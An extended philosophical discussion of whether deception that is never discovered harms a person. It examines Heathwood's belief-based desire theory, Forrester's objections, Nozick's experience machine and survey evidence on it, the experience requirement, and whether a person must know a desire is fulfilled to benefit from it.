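The standard objection to any mental-state theory is that a person could be wrong about everything she cares about and still, according to the theory, have an excellent life. The famous example is life inside an experience machine, but the case of Marta's brother raises the same problem on a small scale. Heathwood's first reply is that the deceived life is high in welfare, but strikes us as bad because it does poorly on other scales, such as dignity, virtue or achievement.

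A life can also be judged on other scales. In his short book *Happiness and Well-Being* (2021), Heathwood describes a student called Korva who is deciding whether to give up factory-farmed meat on moral grounds. If she does, her meals will be less enjoyable, her health will suffer and she'll feel cut off from her family. If the moral arguments are sound, giving it up would make her life morally better but worse for her.

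With Korva, though, we can easily tell the two judgements apart. In cases of deception, many people's first thought is that it is bad *for the deceived person*, which is the judgement that the other scales are supposed to replace. Whether another scale fits also depends on what the false belief is about. A man who wrongly thinks that he has written a great symphony lacks an achievement. Marta hasn't failed at anything or behaved badly, but she lacks her brother's forgiveness. We'd have to count the state of her relationships as a scale separate from how well her life goes for her, when most people would put good relationships near the top of a list of things that are good for someone.

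Heathwood's second reply is that people who aren't persuaded by the first can keep the theory and add that a subjective satisfaction is worth more when the belief is true. A deluded life is then worse than the real life it resembles, even if the two feel the same, and the theory is no longer a mental-state theory. The hedonist can make a matching change, counting pleasure in something true as worth more than pleasure in something false, so the two are still the same theory.

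He doesn't say how much more a true belief should be worth, and the totals depend heavily on the amount. Suppose that truth doubles the value of a satisfaction. Marta's orchestra is now worth 12 and her brother's supposed forgiveness is still worth 10, so her total rises to 18. If he had really forgiven her, it would be 28. She is therefore worse off for being wrong, but the false belief still counts as a large benefit. Someone who thinks the false belief is worth nothing needs a stricter version, in which a satisfaction adds value only if the belief is true. Marta's total is then 2, because she keeps the 6 for the orchestra and still loses 4 over the school.

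### Does the theory recommend self-deception?

Forrester argues that the theory is a bad guide to action. If believing that you have what you want is what makes you better off, you should get the belief in the easiest way. Whenever deceiving yourself is easier than getting the thing, it's irrational to try to get it. Trying is also riskier, since you might succeed and never find out. He calls the result "ersatz well-being".

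Suppose that Ines has worked for years on a mathematical conjecture and wants, with intensity 10, to have proved it. She can make a final attempt that has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, and she'll know whether it has. Or she can take a pill that will make her permanently certain that she has proved it and will also make her forget the pill. The attempt has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and the pill has a value of 10, so the theory implies that the pill is better for her.

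One answer is that no such pill exists, and that ordinary self-deception tends not to last. Heathwood distinguishes what is good in itself from what is good all things considered. Drinking from a polluted river when you're thirsty is good in itself, because it satisfies a desire, but bad all things considered, because you then spend days ill and wanting not to be. A false belief could be bad in the same way if you find out next year that it's false. This answer probably covers most real cases, but Forrester already grants that believing you have what you want and actually having it usually go together, and his objection is about the cases where they don't.

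Another answer is that people want not to be deceived. But on this theory that desire works like any other, so Ines only has to believe that she isn't deceived. If the desire has intensity 5, it adds 5 to both the pill and the honest attempt. It counts against the pill, at most, by making her briefly uncomfortable as she swallows it.

A better answer is to question the word "irrational". Forrester's conclusion follows only if rationality always requires doing what is best for oneself, and Heathwood doesn't think it does. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) discusses someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto himself to save five strangers. Heathwood says this isn't in the person's interest, but he is confident that it isn't irrational. Ines can likewise refuse the pill because she wants a proof, without being confused about her own welfare. Her refusal is also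 weak evidence about whether the pill would be good for her, since people often give up things that would be good for them for something they care about more.

A narrower charge remains, that the theory gives Ines no *self-interested* reason to prefer the proof. Forrester thinks the theory is wrong about this too, because people who try to improve their lives try to change the world, not their beliefs. If a lonely man resolves to improve his life by finding friends, but only comes to believe that he has them, he does seem to have failed at what he set out to do. But anyone who reacts this way already thinks that falsely believing you have something is a poor substitute for having it. So this is the objection from deception again, made from the point of view of the person choosing rather than someone looking at her life afterwards. It gives a desire theorist who shares that reaction another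 reason to reject Heathwood's view, but it won't persuade someone who doesn't.

The variant in which truth adds value avoids the advice to take the pill if the bonus is large enough. If a true belief is worth twice as much as a false one, Ines's attempt is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17, and she should make it. With a bonus of only 10 per cent, the attempt is worth 8.9, and she should still take the pill. At these odds, the bonus must be more than about 22 per cent for the attempt to be the better choice.

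Ines could also take a shortcut without deceiving herself. A different pill could make her stop caring about the proof and want only to have made an honest effort, which she knows she has. She would then really have what she wanted. Theories that require actual fulfilment don't by themselves rule this out, and neither does Forrester's own theory, which adds that a person benefits only if she is aware that her desire is fulfilled. He can fairly reply that Ines at least gets something real in this case, but she has still made herself better off by changing her desires instead of working on the conjecture.

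### Whether Heathwood still holds the 2006 view

Heathwood still holds the theory, with changes, and he now seems less sure about deception. The biggest change is in the 2019 paper, where he distinguishes two senses of "desire". In one sense, you want whatever you are disposed to try to get, and in the other, you want only what genuinely appeals to you. If you let a friend have the last slice of pizza because you think you ought to, while longing for it yourself, you did what you most wanted in the first sense but not in the second. Heathwood now thinks that only the second kind of desire matters to well-being. He also doubts that the theory needs to count only intrinsic desires, and expects the new distinction to be a better way of excluding desires that don't matter.

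The new distinction also helps his account of pleasure. Feldman describes a woman, Lois, who is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She wants not to be eaten by one and is certain that she won't be, but she feels no joy about it. *Happiness and desire satisfaction* first defines being happy about something as wanting it to be so and believing that it is, which is almost exactly the 2006 account of pleasure. Heathwood accepts that Lois refutes this definition, and he repairs it by requiring the kind of desire that involves genuine appeal. Lois has no such desire about dinosaurs, because the danger is too remote to stir her feelings.

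The same paper treats the negative side differently. In the 2006 account, wanting something and believing you don't have it made you worse off. In the new account, a person is unhappy about something only if she is *averse* to it and believes it is the case. If the account of welfare changes in the same way, Marta loses 4 over the school only if she is averse to its closing, and merely wanting it open isn't enough.

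But he hasn't made truth a requirement. Near the end of the paper he calls "affective subjective desire satisfaction" the basic good, which is the 2006 theory with the new sense of "desire". He also acknowledges that the claim that well-being depends only on experience is much more controversial than the same claim about happiness. The 2019 paper answers the problem of remote desires with the 2006 solution and refers to an unpublished paper that develops it. *Curriculum Vitae* (Heathwood 2025) lists that paper as still in progress, along with a book on well-being and desire, and also lists a March 2025 talk entitled "Desire Satisfactionism as a Mental-State Theory".

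Other passages fit the theory less well. In the 2019 paper, Heathwood lists avoiding the experience-machine objection among the attractions of the desire approach. It does avoid the objection if desires have to be fulfilled, but not if believing that they are is enough. In the 2021 book, he again lists the handling of deception as a possible advantage of the simple desire theory, and says he is "of two minds" about such cases. He can't deny that something is wrong with a deceived person's life, which may lack respect, dignity, achievement, love and friendship, but it also sounds wrong to him to say that the deception has harmed the person. This repeats his first reply from 2006, less confidently and with a longer list of what may be missing from the person's life.

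### Whether it is still a desire theory

Forrester thinks that Heathwood's theory isn't a desire theory. In his view, desire theorists are united by the claim that people benefit from the satisfaction of their desires, whereas on Heathwood's theory they benefit from believing that their desires are satisfied. Heathwood admits that, on his view, something can be good for a person without satisfying any of her desires. He replies that the same is true of a widely held kind of desire theory, on which what's good for you is getting what you *would* want if you were fully informed. You might not actually want those things, so getting them might not satisfy any of your desires.

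The comparison only partly works. The informed version of you may be imaginary, but you still have to get what she would want, whereas on Heathwood's theory you only have to believe you have what you want.

A stronger defence appeals to the reasons people wanted a desire theory in the first place. For Heathwood, the most important is an idea he takes from Peter Railton, that nothing can be good for a person if she would be completely indifferent to it. His theory respects this idea, arguably better than the simple desire theory, which counts a stranger's recovery as good for Parfit even though he never hears of the stranger again. On Heathwood's theory, Marta's own desires also determine which beliefs are good for her and how good they are. Believing that her brother has forgiven her would not be good for her if she didn't care about him.

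Other people wanted a desire theory because they thought that what matters is getting what you want, not just feeling as if you had. Heathwood no longer describes the result as neutral between the two traditions. He argues in the 2021 book that if pleasure is made of desire and belief, a hedonism built on it is "most fundamentally a desire-based theory", so he advises committed hedonists to reject his analysis of pleasure. A hedonist who ignores this advice can still keep all the same verdicts about which lives go well. But a desire theorist who cared about actually getting what you want has to accept that Marta would be no better off if her brother had really forgiven her.

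## Lives built on a deception that is never discovered

Suppose Marta dies believing that her brother has forgiven her, when he never did. On Heathwood's theory, her mistake did not make her life any worse for her. Philosophers usually test that verdict on lives where the deception is larger and is never discovered.

Parfit begins with a small case in which he strongly wants other people not to deceive him, but they do and he never finds out. He compares two theories that differ only in which of his preferences count. The Success Theory counts all his preferences about his own life, so the deception is bad for him. What he calls *Preference-Hedonism* counts only his preferences about features of his life that he can detect by introspection. He can detect in this way that he believes nobody is deceiving him, but not whether the belief is true, so on this theory the deception does him no harm.

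According to Preference-Hedonism, an experience is good because the person wants it while having it, even if it isn't pleasant. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. A Preference-Hedonist can agree that this was better for him. But suppose a drug had left Freud feeling lucid while his thoughts were nonsense. If he couldn't tell the difference, a Preference-Hedonist has to say that he lost nothing.

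On the Success Theory, by contrast, being deceived is bad for people only because they don't want to be deceived. An objective list theorist thinks it is bad for them anyway, and that this is why they don't want it. The two theories therefore disagree about someone who doesn't mind. Imagine a husband who sincerely prefers that his wife lie to him if she ever has an affair. If she has one and lies about it, he may still lose out because he wanted her to be faithful, but on the Success Theory the lying does him no further harm.

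### Friends who ridicule a man behind his back

The popular saying "what you don't know can't hurt you" expresses the view that undiscovered deception is harmless. Nagel (1970) points out in *Death* that this view implies it is no misfortune for a man if his friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely, as long as he doesn't suffer as a result.

Nagel objects that it's more natural to say people suffer when they learn of a betrayal because being betrayed is bad. Someone who thinks that only suffering matters has to say the reverse, that betrayal is bad because people suffer when they learn of it. If Nagel is right, the betrayal was already bad before they found out.

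This argument is persuasive but incomplete. It's also reasonable to be upset on learning that an avalanche has killed a stranger, because something terrible happened, even though it wasn't terrible *for the person hearing the news*. So reasonable distress shows only that something bad has come to light. Nagel's view gets some support from the fact that people who discover a betrayal usually feel sorry for themselves, and don't merely disapprove of their friends. A hedonist can reply that betrayal normally harms people in ways they notice, and that the self-pity is a habit learned from those cases. The hedonist must then say that it is a mistake to pity the man who never finds out.

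Nagel also describes an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him in the condition of a contented infant. Most people would call this a disaster for him, even though he doesn't mind it. But the injury changes his experiences enormously, so a hedonist can say he has lost the richer pleasures he would otherwise have had. To test whether something can harm a person without affecting her experience, we need cases in which her experience stays the same.

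### The experience machine

In the most famous case, artificial experiences replace a whole life. *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) describes a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. You could choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, coming out briefly to choose the next two. While in the tank, you wouldn't know that you were there. In a version Nozick published in 1989, you enter for life and forget having done so.

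Nozick expected people to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and gave three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and there is no answer to whether someone floating in a tank is brave or kind. And they want contact with something deeper than a world that other people have made up.

He doesn't state the argument in steps, but it can be set out like this:

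1. If only mental states matter to well-being, then a life in the machine, with the best experiences it can give, is at least as good for a person as any other life.
2. Most people who understand the offer would refuse it.
3. The best explanation is that they think life in the machine would be worse *for them* than a real life, and that they are right.
4. So something other than mental states matters to well-being.

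The argument applies to every mental-state theory, including hedonism, Preference-Hedonism and Heathwood's, because the machine can supply whatever experiences or beliefs a theory counts as good. Theories that require desires to be fulfilled mostly escape it, because most people want things that the machine can't give them. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, some people do want to plug in, and a desire theory implies that they would be better off if they did. Nozick himself didn't rest his case on desire. By 1989 he held that a connection to reality matters whether or not we want it, and that we want it because it matters.

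The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Hawkins (2016) argues in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* that people could refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to their own good. Nozick rules out one such reason, the wish to stay and help others, by supposing that everyone else can plug in too. But Hawkins says that she would refuse because she would never learn what became of the people she loves, and that she would want to know this whether or not it was good for her. If other people are like her, a hedonist can accept that they would all refuse and still say that the machine offers the best life.

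Setting such reasons aside and looking only at the self-interested ones would help, but Hawkins points out that telling them apart already requires a theory of well-being. If we assume that wanting contact with reality is self-interested, we have assumed what the argument was supposed to prove.

The argument requires only that life in the machine not be the best life, though another common misreading is that it requires such a life to be bad. Someone who values both happiness and reality could consistently advise a person in constant pain to plug in.

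### What people say they would choose

Philosophers long took the second premise for granted. Weijers tested it in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) by giving Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, 66 of whom (84 per cent) chose reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hindriks and Douven used a shorter version in 2018 and found that 71 per cent chose reality.

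About a third of the people who refused the machine in Weijers's survey weren't answering the question, because they rejected something the scenario told them to assume. Some, for instance, worried that the machine would break down. Löhr found in 2018 that among people who chose reality, 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of others had either ignored a stipulation or imagined something extra. But even if we leave out the third of Weijers's refusers who resisted the scenario, about 44 students still chose reality and 13 chose the machine.

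A more serious worry is *status quo bias*, the tendency to prefer things as they are just because they are that way. Everyone who hears Nozick's story starts out in reality, so refusing the machine also means keeping the life they have. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place in a machine, and to say whether they wanted to leave.

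| Who ran the survey | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's machine, starting from reality | 84% chose reality (66 of 79) |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter the machine, in a shorter version | 71% chose reality |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for life in a maximum-security prison | 13% chose reality (3 of 24) |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine, with the status quo emphasised | 59% chose to stay in the machine |
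| Smith | A similar choice, put to a more varied group in two countries | 71% chose to stay in the machine |

De Brigard tried two further versions. In one he said nothing about what real life was like, and in the other he told students that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. The students split roughly evenly in both.

We can learn little from the prison result, because someone can value reality and still not want to spend a lifetime in jail for it. The Monaco result is much more surprising. About half the students turned down a life that was real and luxurious, which is hard to explain unless they were attached to the life they had. Not all of that attachment has to be bias, since leaving the machine means losing everyone you know, or thought you knew. Smith criticised De Brigard's scenarios for treating relationships differently from Nozick's.

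Attachment to the status quo can't be the whole explanation, either. If it were, about as many people would stay in the machine as refuse to enter it. But 84 per cent chose reality when they started there, while only about half chose the machine when they started in it and knew nothing about life outside. This suggests that people are also drawn to reality for some other reason. The comparison is rough, because De Brigard had only 24 students in each group and his machine offers more of the life you have now, whereas Nozick's offers extraordinary pleasure.

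Because of that difference, Hawkins also thinks De Brigard's results can't be used to choose between theories of well-being. On a mental-state theory, the best life in the machine is at least as good as any other, but an ordinary life in the machine need not be better than an unknown life outside.

Weijers tried to make Nozick's scenario a fairer test with three changes. He removed features that seemed to distract people, asked what would be best for a stranger instead of for the respondent, and described the stranger as having already lived partly in a machine and partly in reality, so that he had no status quo to lose. The changes raised the share choosing the machine by about 16, 12 and 12 percentage points respectively, and slightly more than half of the students chose it in the final version. An earlier round of the survey isolated the last change. Without it, 45 of 93 students (48 per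 cent) thought that the stranger should connect, compared with 75 of 124 (60 per cent) with it. The difference is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

Weijers concludes that his final scenario gives no strong evidence for or against mental-state theories. This is a fair reading if the argument depends on nearly everyone refusing, and it means that the machine isn't the conclusive refutation of hedonism that many philosophers have called it. But an even split isn't neutral between the theories, because Weijers described the experiences in the machine as vastly more enjoyable. On a hedonist theory, everyone should have recommended it to the stranger. Nearly half didn't, and those who did might still have thought that the stranger was giving something up.

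### Comparing two finished lives

An example from Shelly Kagan avoids the problems with asking people to choose. Two businessmen die equally content, each believing that he had a loving wife, adoring children, a thriving company and the respect of his community. One of them was right, but the other's wife was unfaithful, his children and neighbours were using him, and his business partner had stolen so much that the company would soon be bankrupt. The two men's experiences were the same. Did one of them have a better life?

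Hawkins prefers a version of this kind adapted from Roger Crisp. Molly lives happily to a hundred in the real world. Scientists put her twin sister Polly into a machine at birth, where she has exactly the same experiences for exactly as long. Neither twin ever makes a choice about the machine, so neither can be clinging to a familiar life. Both lives are over, so we need not worry that the machine might break down. A mental-state theorist must say the twins' lives were equally good for them, and Hawkins expects anyone who rejects such theories to say Molly's was better.

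Weijers (2017), in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?*, objects that comparisons like these are biased because the undeceived life comes with a "freebie". Suppose you are 95 per cent sure that only experience matters. You should still pick the undeceived life, because it's just as good if you're right and better if you're wrong, so your choice would show only that you aren't certain. A similar comparison would work against any theory. Someone who thinks that only truth, beauty and friendship matter should still pick a happy life containing them over a miserable life that contains them too.

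The objection works if people are asked which life they would *prefer*, which is how Weijers words Kagan's question. It's less effective if they are asked whether the two lives were equally good. A person who is 95 per cent sure that only experience matters should answer that they probably were, yet many people firmly believe that they weren't. Still, people can easily confuse the two questions, and those who know that they lose nothing by favouring the undeceived man may not examine their reasons very closely.

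Weijers also doubts that we can imagine the two businessmen having the same experiences. A wife deceiving her husband might hug him less tenderly, and in real life people often find out. We also know about the affair while judging the man's life, and can't make ourselves forget it.

In Weijers's own replacement case, the deceived person is happier. Jenny and her husband Fred, both atheists, love talking about the flaws in religious arguments. Fred secretly converts but keeps up the conversations because she enjoys them. His new faith also makes him a more attentive husband. Jenny dies without suspecting anything. In the alternative, Fred never converts, and Jenny has a less happy life with no great deception in it. Weijers asks which Jenny has the better life.

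People now have to give up some of Jenny's happiness to choose the life in which she isn't deceived, but this comparison can give a clear result in only one direction. If people choose the less happy Jenny, they must think that her not being deceived is worth something. If they choose the happier one, they may still think that the deception is bad for her, but not bad enough to change their choice. The happier Jenny also has a more devoted husband, which many people would count as good for her apart from how it feels. A cleaner test would keep Fred's devotion the same, vary only Jenny's enjoyment, and measure how much more enjoyment the deceived Jenny needs before people choose her life.

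### Can well-being differ when experience doesn't?

Someone who thinks that Molly and Polly were equally well off may be relying on a general principle, the *experience requirement*. According to this principle, any two people whose lives are exactly alike from the inside are equally well off, and the same holds for one person in two possible situations. James Griffin coined the phrase in 1986 while discussing why desire theorists reject the idea.

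Alwood (2023) defends the requirement in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being* and sets out several arguments for it. One builds on Kagan's principle that nothing can benefit people without changing their bodies or minds. This principle alone isn't enough to establish the requirement, because a harmless lump that a woman never notices changes her body but not her experience. Alwood suggests adding that the person must be able to be aware of the change. But someone who thinks undiscovered betrayal is harmful has no reason to accept that addition.

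Ben Bramble defends the experience requirement by arguing that it would explain why nothing that happens after people die can benefit or harm them, since the dead don't experience anything. But a simpler explanation is that nothing can be good or bad for someone at a time when she no longer exists. This doesn't rule out harming a living person without her knowledge. Besides, Parfit's Success Theorist and Nagel would reject Bramble's premise, because both think that a person can be worse off because of what happens after her death.

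A third argument starts from the fact that only sentient beings have well-being, while stones and thermostats have none. The requirement seems to explain this, because if all differences in well-being are differences in experience, nothing can go better or worse for a thing that has no experiences. But other theories can explain it too. Suppose people benefit only when they enjoy something that really is as they think it is. A stone can't enjoy anything, so it can't benefit. Molly and Polly can both enjoy things, and their experiences are identical, but Molly is better off because her friends exist and Polly's don't. So sentience can be necessary for well-being without experience alone determining how much well-being someone has.

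Alwood reports that the philosopher Eden Lin has rejected all three arguments and concluded that there isn't sufficient reason to accept the experience requirement. Alwood thinks the arguments remain plausible and adds one of his own. He sharpens Railton's idea about indifference into the claim that something benefits a person only if she has a positive feeling about it, which he treats as a more precise version of the requirement.

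Alwood's principle limits what can benefit a person, but it doesn't imply that people with the same experiences are equally well off. It rules out benefits that a person never feels anything about, such as the stranger's recovery, if the person never learns of it. Molly enjoys her friendships, so they can benefit her. Polly has the same warm feelings but no real friendships to benefit from, so the principle allows that Molly's real friendships are better than Polly's false ones.

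A similar ambiguity affects what we can conclude from the machine. Hawkins says that rejecting mental-state theories doesn't require rejecting the experience requirement, but she uses the name for the weaker claim that anything affecting a person's well-being has to enter her experience. A theory on which facts about a person's life are good or bad for her only if she knows them is consistent with this claim, but it isn't a mental-state theory. On this theory, the undeceived businessman benefits from having a faithful wife. The deceived one doesn't get that benefit, but the affair doesn't harm him, because he never learns of it. The theory conflicts with the strict requirement, since the two men have the same experiences and one is better off. So if Molly's life was better than Polly's, hedonism and the strict requirement are both false, but the weaker claim could still be true.

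L.W. Sumner, whose theory Hawkins discusses, holds that well-being is happiness that doesn't depend on false information and that rests on values which are genuinely the person's own. On this theory, a person can be worse off than she thinks if facts she doesn't know would undermine her happiness, but she can't be better off than she thinks, because there is no well-being without happiness. The sleeping football fan therefore gets nothing from her team's victory, while the deceived businessman is badly off. Sumner says his theory keeps an experience requirement because it makes happiness necessary, but it has no such requirement under either of the definitions above.

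### What the machine leaves out

If a deceived life is worse, we should be able to say what it lacks. The futurist Greg Stock predicted that pills would replace the joy of scientific discovery because they would be more fun than doing the science. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky (2007) recalls replying that he would never take one. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if somebody really discovers something and somebody takes joy in it. He wouldn't value a screensaver producing beautiful pictures in a closed room that nobody ever entered, but he also doesn't want the joy without the discovery.

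The pill offered to Ines would make her certain that she had proved her conjecture, but a scientist who takes Stock's pill might feel the joy while knowing that she has discovered nothing. Nobody would be deceiving her. So refusing Stock's pill may just reflect a preference for having something to be joyful about, rather than an objection to deception. Yudkowsky also says that he wouldn't enter a simulated world even if he could forget that it was one, and that objection does cover undetected deception. But he is talking about what he values and the kind of future he wants to bring about, which, as with Hawkins's curiosity, needn't be the same as what is good for him.

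It's also unclear how much Nozick's machine takes away, because "contact with reality" covers several things, including contact with other people. Nozick considers a machine that puts everyone you care about in the same tank and gives you all a shared illusion. He still objects to this, but less. Two people who fell in love there would really love each other, even if the beach they walked on didn't exist. In Polly's machine, the people she talks to aren't real.

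Another question is whether the person's beliefs are false. If Ines proved her conjecture while floating in a tank, she would really have proved it, because a proof doesn't depend on where the mathematician is. She'd be wrong about her office and her colleagues, but she'd be wrong about the proof, which mattered most to her, only if the machine also made her overlook an error in it. Even beliefs about everyday things might be true of the simulated world, just as a video game player can be right about what is in a character's backpack.

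A person can also live partly in a simulation without being deceived about it. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to virtual environments such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment. Their experience is good evidence that a life doesn't need physical surroundings to be worthwhile. It is weaker evidence that deception is harmless, because the users know that they are in a virtual world, and the people they meet there are real.

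Nozick is reluctant to wish an undetected deception on his children. He imagines someone who is proud of his art although critics and friends only pretend to admire it, whose partner is secretly unfaithful and whose children detest him. This example is more useful than Nozick's experience machine because the person lives in the physical world and has plenty of contact with it, but lacks particular things he cares about. He wants those things to be real, not just to enjoy thinking that they are.

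Even here, Hawkins notes, there are two explanations of why his life is worse: his friends' admiration isn't real, and he doesn't know the truth about his own life. Which explanation is right affects whether finding out would do him any good. If the only problem is that he lacks what he wants, the truth would make him miserable without giving him any of it. But if knowledge of his life is good for him in itself, learning the truth would improve his life in one respect, although he might easily be worse off overall.

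## Whether a person must know that a desire is fulfilled to benefit from it

Nozick's proud artist lacks the admiration he wants and doesn't know it. Suppose instead that critics and friends do admire his work, but he has stopped opening his post and assumes that nobody likes it. If only fulfilment matters, their admiration still makes his life better. Many philosophers think it doesn't benefit him until he finds out, but they disagree about what finding out requires.

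There are four conditions to consider. On the weakest, the desire only has to be fulfilled. A stricter condition adds that the person must believe that it is fulfilled, and a still stricter one that she must know it. The strictest is conscious awareness, which Forrester treats as knowledge that is present in the person's experience. The fan on the long flight shows how they differ:

| What happens on the flight | Fulfilment alone | True belief | Knowledge | Awareness |
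|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her team wins, and she sleeps through it and hears nothing | Benefit | None | None | None |
| Her team wins, and her neighbour, misreading a message about another match, tells her so | Benefit | Benefit | None | None |
| Her team wins, the pilot announces it, and she falls into a dreamless sleep | Benefit | Benefit | Benefit | None while she sleeps |
| Her team wins, the pilot announces it, and she is enjoying the news | Benefit | Benefit | Benefit | Benefit |
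| Her team loses, and her neighbour tells her that they won | None | None | None | None |

Knowledge and awareness are *factive*, meaning that nobody can know or be aware of something that isn't true. A fan whose team lost can be completely confident that they won, but she can't know it. Belief isn't factive, so the second condition has to require fulfilment separately. Heathwood's theory doesn't require fulfilment and counts the misinformed fan in the last row as better off, so it isn't one of the four.

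### Forrester's awareness requirement

Forrester defends the strictest condition. On his theory, Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism, a person benefits from a fulfilled desire at a given time only if, at that time, she is aware that the wanted state of affairs obtains and that she wants it. Because a person can be aware only of what is actually the case, the desire and its object must both exist at that time too, which is what "concurrent" means. Forrester treats these conditions as necessary but leaves open whether they are sufficient, since we might also want to exclude pointless or malicious desires.

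The person also has to connect the two pieces of awareness and recognise that what she has is what she wanted. Forrester's example is Lois Lane, who wants to kiss Superman and wants just as strongly not to kiss Clark Kent, without realising that they are the same man. When she kisses him in his Superman costume, she is aware that her first desire is fulfilled, but not that her second is frustrated.

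Forrester thinks knowledge is what allows other things to benefit us, but unlike many objective list theorists, he doesn't count it as good in itself. Learning that his friends were only pretending would not benefit Nozick's artist unless he wanted to know the truth.

Forrester's first argument compares Ann and Beth, twins with exactly the same desires. Both want the town to refurbish its park, and the work is under way, but only Ann is aware of it. Forrester thinks that Ann is better off, and that only an awareness requirement can explain why.

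Ann may instead be better off because she enjoys the news, just as Parfit may be better off because of his relief in the version where he hears about the stranger. The comparison also leaves open how strict the condition should be. Suppose that a third sister, Cleo, believes a rumour that the work has started. Somebody invented the rumour as a prank, but by coincidence it is true. Cleo doesn't know about the park, but she is right about it and just as pleased as Ann. If she is as well off as Ann, the case supports requiring only true belief.

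The second argument is an extreme version of the first. Someone has everything she wants but believes of each thing that she lacks it, and she is miserable every day. An earlier draft by Forrester adds that she has "impeccable but misleading evidence", so she isn't foolish. If fulfilment alone matters, her life is perfect. Forrester finds this absurd, and he thinks we should treat her like her opposite, someone who has nothing she wants but believes she has it all. In his view neither is well off, because each has only half of what a good life needs.

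It's hard to disagree about the miserable woman, but also hard to describe her consistently. Presumably she wants not to be miserable, in which case not all her desires are fulfilled. If she doesn't mind being miserable, she is so unlike anyone we know that we may not be able to trust our reactions to her.

A weaker principle would also explain why the miserable woman's life isn't perfect. In *Knowing well-being*, a draft talk, Wiland argues that you are fully well off if and only if you know that you are. His example is Ivan, who has every good thing a philosopher could list and knows he has them, but still feels that something isn't right. Wiland denies that Ivan is fully well off. But he allows that someone can have a decent life without knowing it, and he distinguishes what makes a life better from whether the person is doing well overall. His principle therefore implies that the woman's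 life isn't perfect, but it allows that a particular thing can benefit her without her knowing about it. Forrester needs more than this principle to show that it can't.

### A dollar for forgetting

Forrester next imagines that someone offers you a dollar to forget that your desires are fulfilled. The desires would stay fulfilled, but you would no longer know it. If knowing makes no difference to whether you benefit, he argues, it would be rational to take the dollar gladly. Since taking it would be a mistake, he concludes that knowing must make a difference. He thinks requiring this knowledge also explains why it makes sense to pay to find out that you have what you want, or to insure yourself against forgetting.

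But the offer is bad for reasons nobody disputes. You would lose the pleasure of knowing that your children are safe, start to worry about them, and waste time trying to get things you already have. The test is fair only if the forgetting has no such effects. If you forget only that a distant cousin passed an exam, and you would never have thought of it again, taking the dollar doesn't seem irrational.

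### Why being right by luck might not be enough

The arguments so far give no reason to require knowledge rather than true belief. Forrester requires knowledge because he thinks true belief is too easy to acquire. Most people have some fulfilled desires that they don't believe are fulfilled. If true belief were enough, they could improve their lives by persuading themselves that *all* their desires are fulfilled, since some of these new beliefs would happen to be true. Forrester dismisses this too as ersatz well-being. He requires the fact and the belief to be causally connected in the right way, which he thinks is also what makes a belief knowledge.

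Persuading yourself of everything at once would be a terrible policy, but that may be because the false beliefs would lead you into bad decisions. It doesn't show that the beliefs that happened to be true are worthless. Forrester also says that a belief that could easily have been wrong isn't reliable enough to secure a person's well-being. That makes the benefit precarious, but the person still benefits while it lasts.

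He admits in a note that he can defend the importance of reliability only by analogy. Some philosophers hold that a creature's well-being or moral status depends on what could have happened as well as what does happen. Raibley, for example, explains why health is good for us by basing well-being on a person's disposition to satisfy her desires. The analogy gives someone who doesn't already accept such views little reason to think that Ann is better off than Cleo.

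The argument is more persuasive when the desire concerns another person. Suppose that Marta's brother has forgiven her, but she believes it only because a cousin forged a letter from him. Her belief is true, yet something seems to be missing, perhaps because she is responding to her cousin's lie rather than her brother's forgiveness. Even so, a knowledge requirement implies that his forgiveness does not benefit her at all, which seems too harsh. The view that a person benefits more when they know their desire is fulfilled would fit this case better.

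Forrester has a different reason for the last step, from knowledge to conscious awareness. He thinks that advanced computers, and the imaginary creatures that philosophers call zombies, which behave like us but experience nothing, could perhaps know things, but he doesn't think anything could be good for them. We could get that result by saying that only conscious beings can benefit, without adding that they must be conscious of each benefit. The addition also counts against his view, because someone who wants a happy marriage and has one would apparently stop benefiting from it whenever she fell asleep or became absorbed in her work.

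### Wanting to know

A desire theorist can explain many of these cases without adding a new requirement, because people usually want to know whether they have what they want. Yu (2022) develops this idea in *Hidden Desires* in response to the case of the sick stranger. Suppose that Parfit's desire for the stranger to recover has a strength of 5, and his desire to know whether the stranger has recovered has a strength of 3. If the stranger recovers and Parfit doesn't hear of it, Parfit gains 5 and loses 3. If he had heard, he would have gained 8. Yu suggests that we overlook Parfit's desire to know and mistake his small gain of 2 for no gain at all.

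There are reasons to accept the wish to know apart from its use in saving the theory. If you want your mother to be happy, you are probably also disposed to find out whether she is, and to feel anxious when you can't. If you didn't care at all about finding out, that would suggest you didn't care about her very much. The same wish explains Forrester's other cases. With these strengths of desire, Ann gets 8 from the park and Beth gets 2. Ann would lose 6 by forgetting, so she should turn down the dollar. The miserable woman couldn't have all her desires fulfilled, because she would want to know that they were.

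Yu's account also improves on Lukas's claim that the benefit is too small to notice. Suppose Parfit keeps meeting strangers and forms a strong wish about each one. Every wish comes true, but he never finds out. On Lukas's view, the small benefits should add up to a large one, whereas Yu can say that most of each benefit is cancelled.

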